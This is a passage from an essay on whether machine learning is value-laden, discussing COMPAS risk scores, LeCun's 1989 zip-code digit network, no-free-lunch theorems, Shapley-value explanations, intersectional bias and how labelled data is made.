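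- *Choosing the data.* Arrest records are easy to obtain, but they omit undetected crimes and include people who did nothing wrong.
- *Designing the model.* Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.
- *Evaluating the model.* Testers can compare predictive values or error rates, and they have to decide how accurate is accurate enough. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, COMPAS gave the reoffender the higher risk band about 64 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Northpointe's own rule of thumb treats 70 per cent as satisfactory.
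- *Using the model.* Somebody decides where "low" ends and what happens to people above that point.

Not all of these choices count against the value-free ideal, which permits values in framing and use. Accuracy alone can justify a separate test for women, although some may object on moral grounds to a court treating men and women differently. The choice of data is partly factual, since surveys of victims can help show how closely arrests follow crime. But if arrests are the only measure available and are less reliable for one group, a developer has to decide whether the tool is good enough to release. Inductive risk then arises inside the work that Jeffrey wanted to keep free of values, because how much checking a probability needs depends on the harm it would do if it were misleading.

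Biddle also stresses that machine learning systems are value-laden in ways similar to human decision-making. The argument is therefore not a reason to prefer judges who work without scores, because those judges must also decide how much risk is too much.

A company can keep the formula behind its risk scores secret. Biddle examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which a defendant challenged the sentence a judge gave him after seeing his COMPAS scores. The state's Supreme Court let judges keep using such scores, as long as the scores did not decide the sentence and came with written warnings. The ruling did not require the company to reveal how it calculated the scores. Such secrecy makes it hard to meet Longino's first condition for objectivity, public venues for criticism. ProPublica could compare the scores with later arrests without being able to examine the assumptions used to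 produce the scores.

### Which values are legitimate?

If some value judgements are unavoidable, developers need a way to tell which are acceptable. Holman and Wilholt classified the proposed ways of doing this, and *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* applies their classification to machine learning and finds that two approaches dominate. Some writers name the values developers should adopt, such as fairness, transparency or anti-racism. Many engineers accept any value that does not make the system perform worse on technical tests.

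The COMPAS dispute shows that people who agree on fairness can still want incompatible things. Technical tests can also miss the harm a system does. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* gives the example of a hiring tool that scores the sentiment of job applications. The tool rates "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive, but a plain statement of interest in a software job as neutral. The tool may measure sentiment correctly and still put applicants from less boastful cultures at a disadvantage.

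The paper proposes that any acceptable answer must at least lead to systems that are adequate in their context. It borrows this idea from the philosopher Wendy Parker, who holds that a scientific model is good or bad only for a purpose. A model must suit what it represents, its users, their method and their circumstances. By this test, nobody could approve or reject COMPAS in general, because the same score might be adequate for offering places on a drug programme but inadequate for deciding the length of a sentence.

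That advice is sensible, but it only works if people have already agreed on a purpose. One county may want to empty an overcrowded jail, while another may want as few crimes as possible by people awaiting trial. The test can show whether a score serves either aim, but not which aim a county should have. The paper presents the test only as a first check, which seems right.

Another approach is to make the value judgement visible and let other people make it. James Johndrow and Kristian Lum (2019) built a method for predicting reoffending in which someone chooses how far the predictions may differ by race. They chose zero because they thought arrest records were biased against Black people, but said that policymakers and ethicists should evaluate that choice. Johnson welcomes the openness but doubts that zero is always right. Women commit fewer crimes than men, so equalising their predictions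 would probably be a mistake. Chouldechova also finds it difficult to justify requiring the same share of each group to be labelled high-risk when predicting reoffending.

Johndrow and Lum could have made their choice for either of two reasons. If Black and white people commit crimes at the same rate and only arrests differ, then removing the difference makes the predictions more accurate, which is consistent with the value-free ideal. If the rates of offending really differ, the adjustment makes the predictions less accurate for the sake of equality. Douglas's rule, that values may affect how much evidence is enough but may not replace it, would forbid presenting figures adjusted for equality as the true probabilities. It would allow a court to use a different threshold, or to decide that detention before trial does too much harm to be worth it. An advantage of the rule is that people who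 disagree about equality can still agree on the figures.

Johnson proposes ethical review boards for machine learning, like those that approve research on human subjects. She wants them to draw on moral philosophy, critical race theory and gender studies. Longino's account suggests also including people who have been scored, since they may question assumptions that experts share. A board would also need some power to require changes, or it would provide a venue for criticism without any uptake.

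In the United States, some of this work had reached policy organisations by 2026. In September, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applied a decision framework from its task force on AI to different tools, each in a hypothetical use. Contextual adequacy requires assessing a tool together with its use in this way. The agency that would have to act on the score then has to consider how much harm a mistake would do.

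## A program that reads handwritten digits

Risk scores are a favourable case for people who think algorithms are value-laden, because a wrong label can lead to someone losing their freedom. Johnson intends her argument from underdetermination to cover all machine learning in real use. If it works, software that only reads digits must be value-laden too. Sterkenburg quotes a 2023 textbook that calls machine learning models "deeply value-laden" because they use inductive inference. He tests the idea on a 1989 program that read the digits in American zip codes.

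### How the program worked

Yann LeCun and six colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained the program on digits from real mail. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The team added more than 3,000 printed digits in 35 fonts, and used 9,840 images for training and 2,707 for testing. Contractors for the Postal Service had already found the ZIP codes and separated the digits, sometimes badly, and some images had the wrong label. The team scaled every digit to 16 by 16 pixels.

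A neural network is a long formula built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. In the first layer of LeCun's network, each unit reads a patch of five by five pixels. The 576 units in one group cover different places but share the same 26 weights, so they detect a single feature, such as a short upright stroke, anywhere in the image. The next layer averages neighbouring results, so that a small shift in the image makes less difference. Two more layers repeat both operations on combinations of features, and ten final units, one for each digit, give the answer. Because units share weights, the network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights.

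Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the correct labels. LeCun's team used backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. After 30 passes through the training images, which took about three days, the network misread 1.1 per cent of them and 3.4 per cent of the test images. All the test errors were on handwritten digits, so the rate for handwriting alone was about 4.6 per cent. The team traced about half of the errors to badly separated digits and another quarter to wrong labels. Vapnik reports in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that people misread about 2.5 per cent of the Postal Service's digits.

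### The learning algorithm and the trained model

People use the word "algorithm" for both learning algorithms and trained models. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns labelled images into a set of weights. It includes the design of the network, which determines what the network could compute, and the training method, which selects one of those possibilities. The trained model is the resulting network, which has fixed weights and assigns a digit to any image. If LeCun's team had run the same learning algorithm on mail from Marseille, where many people write a 1 with a long upstroke, they would have got a different trained model.

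Sterkenburg accepts that values affected the trained model. LeCun's team chose the problem partly for its "great practical value", and a post office that installs such a program may replace the people who sort its mail. Someone also had to judge that handwriting from Buffalo was representative enough.

Inductive risk also arises here. Le Cun and colleagues could lower the error rate on handwriting to 1 per cent by having the program reject the 9 per cent of digits it classified least clearly. They set the thresholds using the test images, so the program would probably do slightly worse on new digits. A post office has to decide whether fewer lost letters are worth the extra work of reading the rejected digits by hand.

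Most of the COMPAS dispute was also about a finished model. But Johnson claims that values enter the inference itself, and Sterkenburg thinks the learning step is the most natural place to look for them. He admits that Johnson may have meant the later decision to accept a model's conclusions, where the argument from inductive risk is stronger.

### No free lunch

Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2²⁵⁶ possible images of this size, and LeCun's team had fewer than ten thousand. A learning algorithm can classify the rest only by making assumptions that do not come from its data. Computer scientists call these assumptions the algorithm's inductive bias, a term that does not imply prejudice.

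Mathematical results called no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning algorithm needs such assumptions. Suppose there are only three possible images, which show the same upright stroke on the left, in the middle and on the right. Each is either a 1 or a 7, so there are eight ways to label all three. A learning algorithm is trained on the left and middle images, both labelled 1. Two of the eight labellings fit this data, and they differ only on the right image.

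| | The third image is a 1 | The third image is a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner guesses 1 | Right | Wrong |
| Learner guesses 7 | Wrong | Right |

Each guess is right in one of the two remaining cases. If the cases count equally, a learner that predicts the pattern will continue does no better on average than one that predicts it will break, or one that guesses at random. The same is true of larger problems, since *k* unseen images can be labeled in 2ᵏ ways, and any guess about one image is right in half of these. In 1996 David Wolpert published the general theorem that every learning algorithm does as well on unseen cases as random guessing when results are averaged equally over all possible problems.

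Another version of the theorem, which does not use an average, shows that for any learning algorithm there is a possible situation in which it will probably do badly. In the example, the learner that guesses 1 fails if the third image is a 7. This version doesn't imply that all learners are equally good, because it leaves open how likely the bad situations are.

### Dotan's argument

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020), the philosopher Ravit Dotan used the no-free-lunch result, a theorem about all learning algorithms, to argue that scientists cannot choose between theories without non-epistemic values. She wanted an argument that did not depend on case studies. In a conference abstract, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, she noted two ways to dismiss examples like Longino's. The examples may show only that scientists are imperfect,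 or that values matter only in politically sensitive subjects. A theorem this general would avoid both objections.

Her argument has four steps.

1. *Learning algorithms are procedures for choosing theories.* They select the hypothesis that best fits a set of data, as scientists do.
2. *Accuracy alone cannot favour one hypothesis over another.* If people assume nothing about the problem, the theorem gives every way of choosing the same expected accuracy on new cases.
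3. *Other epistemic values do not help.* Simplicity, for example, counts as epistemic because people expect simple theories to be true more often. But the second step prevents anyone from using accuracy to justify that expectation.
4. *Non-epistemic values are the natural way to fill the gap.*

In practice, scientists do make assumptions about their problems. Dotan thinks her conclusion still holds, because those assumptions need justification too. She also thinks this challenge differs from Hume's problem of induction, whereas Sterkenburg sees the theorems as a more precise statement of the familiar point that data underdetermine theories.

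### Is every possible world equally likely?

Equal weights are a strong assumption, though the second step treats them as no assumption at all. Suppose a learner has seen a thousand upright strokes in different positions, all of them 1s. If every labelling of the remaining images is equally likely, the chance that the next stroke is a 1 is still one half. The chance that the next hundred are all 1s is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Someone who assigns these probabilities assumes that the images already seen give no information about the rest, so using the average to show that learning fails begs the question.

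Equal weights also change with how the problem is described. An unseen image has one chance in two of being a 7 if the possible labels are "seven" and "not seven", but one chance in ten if they are the ten digits.

Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, also deny that the theorems give all hypotheses the same expected error. This objection defeats the second step as Dotan states it, but Sterkenburg points out that Dotan needs only a weaker premise, that accuracy on past data must be supplemented with further assumptions. The version of the theorem without an average supports this premise. The dispute is then about whether those assumptions must involve non-epistemic values.

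### What LeCun's team assumed about digits

An upright stroke that is a 1 on the left of an image is still a 1 on the right. People know this from experience with writing, and LeCun's team built it into the network through the shared weights and the averaging. They gave a similar reason for having units respond to small patches, which was that combining local features was known to work well for recognising shapes. These assumptions ruled out a huge number of possible labellings before training began, including every one in which moving a 1 slightly to the right makes it a 7.

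Sterkenburg's main reply to Dotan is that such assumptions are factual beliefs about the subject, which designers adopt because they want accurate predictions. Intemann made the same objection about the stone tools. The belief about shifting is plainly factual, because a similar belief about turning would be false. A network that ignored a digit's orientation would confuse 6 with 9.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2024) that scientists mostly build machine learning models without regard to the theories of the field in which they will use them. LeCun's network partly fits that description, since its assumptions concern images in general and early trials suggested that the same method would work for letters. But a general belief about images is still a belief about facts, so their argument does not undermine the reply above, and Dotan cannot use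 it to bring in social values.

She could ask what justifies the belief, which leads back to Hume's problem of induction. Sterkenburg answers that if Hume's sceptical argument succeeds, no assumption about unseen cases has an ultimate justification. Social values can't provide one either, because if they could, they would solve the problem of induction. A wish for equality, for example, gives no reason to expect that tomorrow's 7s will look like today's.

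This seems right about justification, but social values may still sometimes cause people to adopt assumptions, as Longino argued about research on human evolution. Here, though, it is hard to think of a social value that would lead anyone to believe that moving a digit changes which digit it is.

### Empirical risk minimisation

A learning algorithm also needs a rule for using its data. Under the simplest rule, empirical risk minimisation, the algorithm picks from a fixed set of candidate functions the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. A function that makes few mistakes in training may still do badly on new examples, just as a student who has memorised last year's answers may fail this year's exam. The danger grows with what the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik calls the capacity of the set of candidates, which is the largest number of examples, suitably chosen, that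 they can label in every possible way.

In the three-stroke example, a learner that allows all eight labellings has a capacity of three. It can fit any labels, so fitting the first two images doesn't help it predict the label of the third. A learner that assumes position doesn't matter has only two candidates, "all 1s" and "all 7s", and a capacity of one. A single labelled image is enough to rule one of them out.

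Vapnik gives a formula for problems with two labels. Let *E* be a candidate's error rate in training, *R* its true error rate on new examples, *n* the number of training examples and *h* the capacity. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every candidate satisfies

*R* < *E* + √([*h* × (ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) − ln *δ*] / *n*).

With 9,840 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the square root is about 0.095 if the capacity is 10 and about 0.25 if it is 100, so a designer who allows fewer possibilities gets a tighter guarantee. If there are enough examples for the capacity, empirical risk minimisation will very probably choose a candidate almost as accurate as the best one allowed.

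The proof applies to data from any source, provided that the training examples and the later ones are drawn independently from that same source. It does not assume that every possible world is equally likely. But it shows only that the chosen candidate will be close to the best one, and all the candidates may be bad. Whether they include a good one depends on facts about the subject, such as whether a digit stays the same when it is moved.

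Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use this division of labour to explain how some learning methods can be better than others despite the theorems. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as receiving only data, so any bias must be built into it and justified for every problem at once. In many standard methods, however, the user also supplies a model of the particular problem, and this model provides the assumptions. The general rule is then justified relative to that model.

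The guarantee also gives designers a reason to value simplicity even if the world is not simple, because limiting capacity is provably a condition for trusting results from limited data. LeCun's team reasoned this way when they tried to keep the number of independent weights small without making the network too weak for the task. The network in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) had about four times as many weights as the one that misread 3.4 per cent of test images.

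The theory guided the design but did not show that the program worked. LeCun's network presumably had a capacity higher than 10. If its capacity was about equal to the number of weights, which is only a rough guess, the square root comes to 0.89, and the formula would allow almost any error rate. The test images were much better evidence, and designers could also use them to settle many of the choices that theory left open. Vapnik, for example, reports error rates from 5.1 down to 3.3 per cent for one network design combined with different learning principles. Sterkenburg adds that recent networks have enormous capacity and still generalise well, for reasons that the classical theory does not explain.

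### What Sterkenburg concedes

Sterkenburg does not conclude that learning algorithms are value-free. To put a general rule or a belief about digits into practice, designers must make many smaller decisions, and accuracy does not settle all of them. His examples come from the larger of the two networks. The table lists some choices in the project and shows whether social values could give someone a reason to choose differently.

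| Choice | What settled it | Social reason to choose differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem to work on | Practical usefulness and suitable difficulty | Yes |
| Source of the handwriting | Mail from one post office | Yes |
| Shared weights | A belief about shapes | No |
| Curve inside each unit | Convenience in training | No |
| Starting weights | A random draw from a chosen range | No |
| Measure of error in training | Mathematical convenience | Possibly |

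LeCun's team set the starting weights at random, which was more or less a roll of Betz's die. Magnus would point out that choosing to randomise was a practical decision, but it did not require a view about how society should be.

The measure of error, which engineers call the loss function, is harder to classify. Training depends on measuring whether a tiny change in a weight makes the error larger or smaller. The number of misread digits cannot show this, because it stays the same until the network labels some digit differently. LeCun's team therefore minimised the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones, which changes smoothly with the weights.

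This measure gives no extra weight to more harmful mistakes. The first digit of a zip code stands for a large region and the last digits for a small area, so a misread first digit will usually send a letter further astray. A postal service could make the program count such mistakes more heavily. The philosopher K. Karaca holds that measures that treat all mistakes alike merely serve accuracy. Sterkenburg replies that the evidence doesn't force anyone to choose these measures, even if no social value is clearly involved.

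He also doubts that the learning step can be separated from the rest of a project. One can treat the loss function as part of stating the problem, since it defines success, and hold that underdetermination arises only afterwards. On that view, a demand for fairness changes the goal, whereas Johnson suggests that it fills a gap in the evidence. But engineers often write such demands directly into the loss function, which the learning algorithm then uses to select a model.

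Sikorski and Liu are more optimistic about value-free research. They cite the Robot Scientist, a 2004 system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results, and argue that only epistemic values are involved when it constructs and tests hypotheses. The example is relevant to whether a procedure can run without anyone consulting a social value. It is weaker evidence about the choices of the people who designed the procedure, which is where Sterkenburg locates value-ladenness.

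### Is convenience a social value?

Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical considerations count as values in the relevant sense. He cites Henschen, who separates conventional and pragmatic reasons from value-laden ones, and Brown, who finds pragmatic considerations "no less problematic" than other non-epistemic values. If the value-free ideal forbids every reason that does not help to establish what is true, then LeCun's team violated it whenever they saved computing time, and an astronomer violates it by rounding a distance to three figures. An objection that relies on this reading is as trivial as the objection that values are among the causes of everything in science.

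Wanting to finish training in three days is not one of Longino's contextual values, but a choice made for convenience can still have social effects. Using mail from one post office saves effort, but the program may then misread digits more often when they are written by people who learned to write elsewhere. In Ward's terms, those people's interests are goods that the choice affects, even if nobody's view of them motivated it.

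A feature of a program can also have a social motive in one project but not in another. Longino's list of feminist virtues includes a preference for knowledge that people can use without costly equipment. A team that kept its network small so that poor countries could afford to run it would be acting on that value. LeCun's team wanted few independent weights because they expected such a network to read new digits more accurately.

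A team could also put a social value into the learning step by writing a loss function that penalises the program for misreading immigrants' handwriting more often than other people's. That value would both motivate and justify the choice of loss function. LeCun's team did not do this, and their network still learned to read digits. Underdetermination made them rely on assumptions about shapes, but they did not need a view about who deserves to have their mail delivered.

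## Scores that explain a model's decision

LeCun's network misread few digits, but its 2,578 weights do not show why it read a particular 7 as a 1. The reason hardly matters when a letter is lost, but someone denied a loan because of a bank's model may want to know which facts about them counted. Engineers try to find out with feature importance methods, which score each input to a model (a "feature") by how much it contributed to an output.

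For the simplest models, the scores are easy to calculate. Suppose a bank's model adds 2 points of risk for every missed payment and subtracts 1 point for every year in the same job. The average applicant has missed one payment and spent four years in their job. An applicant with three missed payments and two years in the job scores 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 for payments and −1 × (2 − 4) = 2 for time in the job. These scores add up to 6, the difference between this applicant's risk and the average applicant's. In most modern models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so this calculation doesn't work.

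### Two sets of scores for one model

A popular solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much their joining raises the earnings. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining. To explain a model, engineers treat its inputs as the members and its output as the earnings. SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses this idea.

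Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the conditions that make Shapley's rule attractive. Members who add the same amount to every group get equal credit, members who never add anything get none, and when someone combines two games, each member's credit is the sum of their credits in the two. No other way of sharing out the full earnings meets all three conditions. But Shapley's proof takes each group's earnings as given, and a model that takes two numbers has no output for one, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of the missing number. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that a single model therefore has many Shapley values.

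One example is a model that outputs its first input and ignores its second, which in the data is always a copy of the first. Both inputs average 0, and in the case being explained both equal 1. The output is 1, so the two inputs' scores must add up to 1, the difference between this output and the average output.

The expected output is 0 when neither input is known and 1 when the first input is known, with or without the second. The two standard versions differ only when the second input alone is known. The interventional version fills in the first input with values from the whole dataset, which average 0, so the expected output is 0. The observational version uses only the values that the first input takes when the second is 1, which are always 1, so the expected output is 1.

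| Order of joining | Interventional: first input | Interventional: second input | Observational: first input | Observational: second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Second, then first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average (the score) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The interventional scores measure how the output would change if someone changed one input and left the other alone. The observational scores measure how much knowing an input's value helps predict the output. Someone who sees only the second input can predict the output perfectly, although the model never uses that input.

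Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through nearly the same case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* and conclude that the interventional version is right. They argue that we want to know what caused the output, and that the numbers entered into a program cause its output regardless of how the things they describe are related.

Kumar and colleagues find problems with both versions. The interventional one requires running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and the model's behaviour on these may be irrelevant to real cases. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so the explanations made them look fair.

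The observational scores depend on which inputs the analyst lists. In the example, the first input scores 1 with no copy listed, 1/2 with one copy and 1/3 with two. Kumar and colleagues note that if the first input is a sensitive attribute such as race, and the copy is an innocuous variable that tracks it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures.

Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed a version that reverses the interventional result. It counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. If the second input is known to cause the first, the second scores 1 and the first scores 0.

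### Hancox-Li and Kumar's criticism

Elizabeth Kumar, that critique's lead author, later wrote about the same methods with the philosopher Leif Hancox-Li. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) argue that the search for one best method assumes a view from nowhere, which Haraway called the god trick. Developers call a property of their method "desirable" without saying for whom or for what purpose, and some hope for a universal benchmark to rank every method.

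They also object to using formal axioms in place of context. One common axiom requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. The axiom suits a model that adds up separate effects, like the bank's model above, but it can mislead people about a model in which inputs work together. If an alarm sounds only when both of its switches are on, each switch scores 0.5, the same as if each produced half the noise. Hancox-Li and Kumar say that researchers who impose the axiom have chosen mathematical tractability over the complexity of the real case. As with LeCun's decisions about training, the motive for that choice may be convenience rather than a view about society.

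Their history of the field has a similar limit. They trace the emphasis on predictive accuracy to the statistician Leo Breiman, who counted a variable as important if deleting it seriously harmed predictions, and they connect his outlook with work under government contracts. In Ward's terms, this shows that social circumstances were among the causes of the standard, but not that the standard needs a social justification.

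The third complaint is that developers rarely ask the people affected. When researchers do test explanations on people, they often recruit them through general survey sites and tell them little about what the predictions are for. Hancox-Li and Kumar make six recommendations:

- Involve people with little power in designing explanations, especially when a model allocates something they need, such as housing or health care.
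- Test explanations on the people who will use them, with real problems, and be wary of benchmarks.
- Design displays that discourage overconfidence, for example by showing several accounts of a model together.
- Ask who defined the problem and what they left out.
- Use formal methods where they help, and state their limits.
- Let people explore a model interactively instead of handing them a finished chart.

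### A social value or a clearer question?

A year earlier, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including SHAP's two creators, had argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version of the scores depends on the purpose. They described interventional scores as "true to the model" and observational scores as "true to the data". *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same advice.

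Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model on an online lender's records to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then set the features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit among genes that vary together, while the model used only some of them.

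This answer seems right about the example with two inputs. Longino's argument concerns evidence compatible with rival hypotheses, but here we know everything about the model and the data. Neither further evidence nor a social value could show that 1 and 0 are the true scores. The word "contributed" has more than one meaning, as "aggressive" did in Altmann's discussion of animals, and once someone picks a meaning, the scores can be calculated.

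In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) extend this reasoning to a much wider family of methods. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). In their view, it usually makes little sense to ask which explanation is correct. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report the assumptions behind their scores.

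*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models, exact Shapley values give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. People who state their question clearly may therefore find that Shapley values are the wrong tool for it, if they are asking which features are relevant in this sense. This objection is also about accuracy, so a defender of the value-free ideal can welcome it.

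Social values have a clearer role in choosing the question. The value-free ideal allows this, but the choice can go wrong in ways that a clearer definition alone won't reveal. Hancox-Li and Kumar give the example of the loan experiment, in which Chen and colleagues presented the interventional scores as useful to applicants who want to improve their chances. They measured that usefulness by changing one feature at a time, which real applicants can seldom do.

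Suppose the first input in the example is income and the second is hours worked, each measured from its average in suitable units. The interventional score for hours is 0, because the model uses only income. But an applicant who works more hours will earn more, and the model's output will change. The score correctly describes what happens when someone edits the hours on the form, which is useful to an engineer, but it is a poor basis for advising the applicant. Good advice requires knowing what causes what in the applicant's life.

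Concern for applicants could lead a researcher to notice this mistake, but facts about work and pay are enough to show that it is a mistake. An applicant would probably have spotted it at once. The case therefore supports Longino's advice about criticism better than it supports the claim that values must fill a gap.

The choice between observational and interventional scores can also decide an audit in advance. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but it still received a nonzero observational score because it is correlated with the inputs. They point out that observational scores can help reveal a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. The interventional score for an excluded feature is always zero. A bank that removed race from its model and then cited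 the zero as evidence that race had no influence would fail Anderson's test, because the audit could not have had any other result.

### The bias that an average hid

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, argue that technical experts working alone will miss some kinds of bias even if they apply the tools correctly. They made up hiring data for 120 applicants and trained a neural network on them. The network received each applicant's teamwork skills, relevant experience, willingness to work nights, gender and race. Huang and colleagues built in a strong bias against Black women and none against Black men, white women or white men. The network rejected all ten Black women, compared with an average rejection rate of 72 per cent, although their average qualifications were the same as everyone else's.

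They then ran SHAP and averaged the size of each feature's scores over all 120 applicants. Night shifts and experience appeared to be the main factors, with race and gender playing only a minor part. An analyst might well have dismissed the race and gender scores as noise, because a network trained on unbiased data also showed small scores for both. When Huang and colleagues averaged over only the ten Black women, the scores for race and gender were much higher.

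Averaging is probably the main cause. Ten people are a twelfth of the pool, so a score of 0.6 that only they receive shrinks to 0.05 in the overall average. Huang and colleagues also blame SHAP itself, because it cannot change race and gender as a unit. Suppose a model subtracts 1 point from Black women and nothing from anyone else, and we compare a Black woman with a white man. Whichever feature we change first has no effect, and changing the second subtracts the full point, so race and gender each score −0.5. She would get the same scores from a model that subtracted half a point from every Black person and half a point from every woman, so the scores don't show which form the bias takes. The further claim that SHAP systematically understates the size of the bias seems too strong, since her two scores in this example add up to the whole penalty.

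Counting rejections by race and gender would also have raised suspicion without an explanation tool, but somebody has to think of making that count. Huang and colleagues recall a lawsuit against General Motors, where every Black woman at a plant in St Louis lost her job in 1974. The judge dismissed the claim of discrimination because the company still employed white women and Black men. Kimberlé Crenshaw later used the case to develop the idea of intersectionality, that race and gender can combine to create a disadvantage that neither produces alone.

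Huang and colleagues argue against relying on software to search every combination, because outsiders do not know about many biases and real hiring systems use around a hundred features. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs, and some of these will show large differences by chance, so it helps to know where to look. Huang and colleagues propose "integrated" explainable AI, in which people from affected groups help choose and adapt the tools, and analysts use several methods that miss different things.

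The argument gives a good reason to involve such people, but here they contribute knowledge. Whether the network rejected Black women because of their race and gender is a factual question, even if concern about injustice leads someone to ask it. A defender of the value-free ideal could adopt the whole proposal for the sake of accuracy, just as they could accept Kitcher's argument for including researchers who may think of missing hypotheses.

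### Designing with feminist concepts

Goda Klumbytė, a researcher at the University of Kassel, has tried to bring feminist ideas into the design stage. In *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design*, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) describe a series of workshops in 2021 that covered one concept a day while participants designed imaginary machine learning systems. To explore situated knowledge, participants examined the standpoints of their own disciplines and asked which communities they felt accountable to. In other exercises, they traced how their system depended on institutions and cultural norms, and wrote stories about it from several people's perspectives, including those of marginalised people.

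The organisers also planned a related session at an Italian conference that July. Small groups would use one concept to change the usual flowchart for building a machine learning system, according to the University of Kassel's *CritML Workshop at CHItaly 2021*.

Klumbytė and colleagues report that participants in the series moved from discussing fairness towards discussing justice, and paid more attention to power and context. These were changes in what participants said and designed. Nobody built the systems or compared the designs with those of people who had skipped the exercises, so the workshops do not show that feminist concepts lead to better software. The exercises may still have helped participants notice assumptions, which was much of their purpose.

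In *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) apply these ideas to explanations. They want designers to ask who benefits from an explanation, who can understand it and what it leaves out. They also want explanations to give people "response-ability", the capacity to evaluate a system critically and answer back. A refused applicant, for example, would need a way to contest the decision as well as a list of scores.

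All these proposals assume that explanations work better when people design them for a particular audience. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite suggestive evidence from two studies of SHAP. In one, it did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, and many of them trusted charts they could not describe. In the other, its explanations fitted people's intuitions well. These results indicate that a tool can succeed at one job and fail at another, but neither shows that tailoring an explanation to its audience helps. To test that, researchers would have to give some applicants a standard chart and others an explanation designed with applicants, then compare how well each group understood the decision and whether they managed to change or contest it.

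Tailoring also takes more work. SHAP is popular partly because a programmer can apply it to almost any model with little effort. Klumbytė and colleagues would resist that kind of scaling and attend to each case instead, but they leave open how far for-profit companies would accept this.

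## Labelled data and who decides what is correct

Feature importance scores describe how a model uses its inputs, but not whether the answers it learned from were correct. LeCun's team could call some of the post office's labels wrong because whoever addressed the envelope meant a particular digit. Many programs learn from judgements that nobody can check in this way, such as whether a joke is offensive. Somebody then has to decide whose judgement counts as correct.

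### Whose common sense?

Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) was an early application of feminist theories of knowledge to AI. One of its main examples is Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat began building in 1984. Lenat's staff wrote the entries by hand to give computers knowledge that people seldom state. Stanford Magazine gives a few examples: you get wet if you go out in the rain, parents are older than their children, and Cal can't win the Big Game. The last is a joke about the yearly football game between Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, and only Stanford supporters would count it as common sense.

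Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1990 about a "consensus reality" that professors, waitresses and six-year-olds share. According to a blog post by the Semantic Web Company, Adam replied that the person assumed in Cyc was a white, middle-class, professional man. For example, the builders tagged a claim about driving over the speed limit as "knowledge" instead of "belief" because they considered it uncontroversial, but people in a different position might have disagreed. In *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, Adam and Furnival write that AI systems can appear "perspectiveless", which is close to what Haraway called the god trick.

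This objection applies to entries on which people's experience differs, so it doesn't affect the one about rain. Where it does apply, the builders' social position plausibly influenced what they wrote, even if nobody had a political motive. Sherron, in *Constructing Common Sense*, shares the worry about minority views but thinks one can defend Cyc against some of the criticism. She adds that neglecting those views harms the project itself. A defender of the value-free ideal could agree, because gaps make a store of common sense less accurate.

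### How a majority vote makes a label

Most developers now get such judgements from paid labellers. To build a filter for "toxic" posts, which include hate speech, abuse and other offensive language, they hire workers through websites such as Prolific and show each post to a few of them. They usually resolve disagreements by a majority vote, an average or an expert's ruling (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026, *Label from Somewhere*). They then train a program on the merged labels and usually test it on more labels of the same kind.

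Suppose five people label four posts.

| Post | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Coded insult | fine | fine | fine | fine | toxic | fine |
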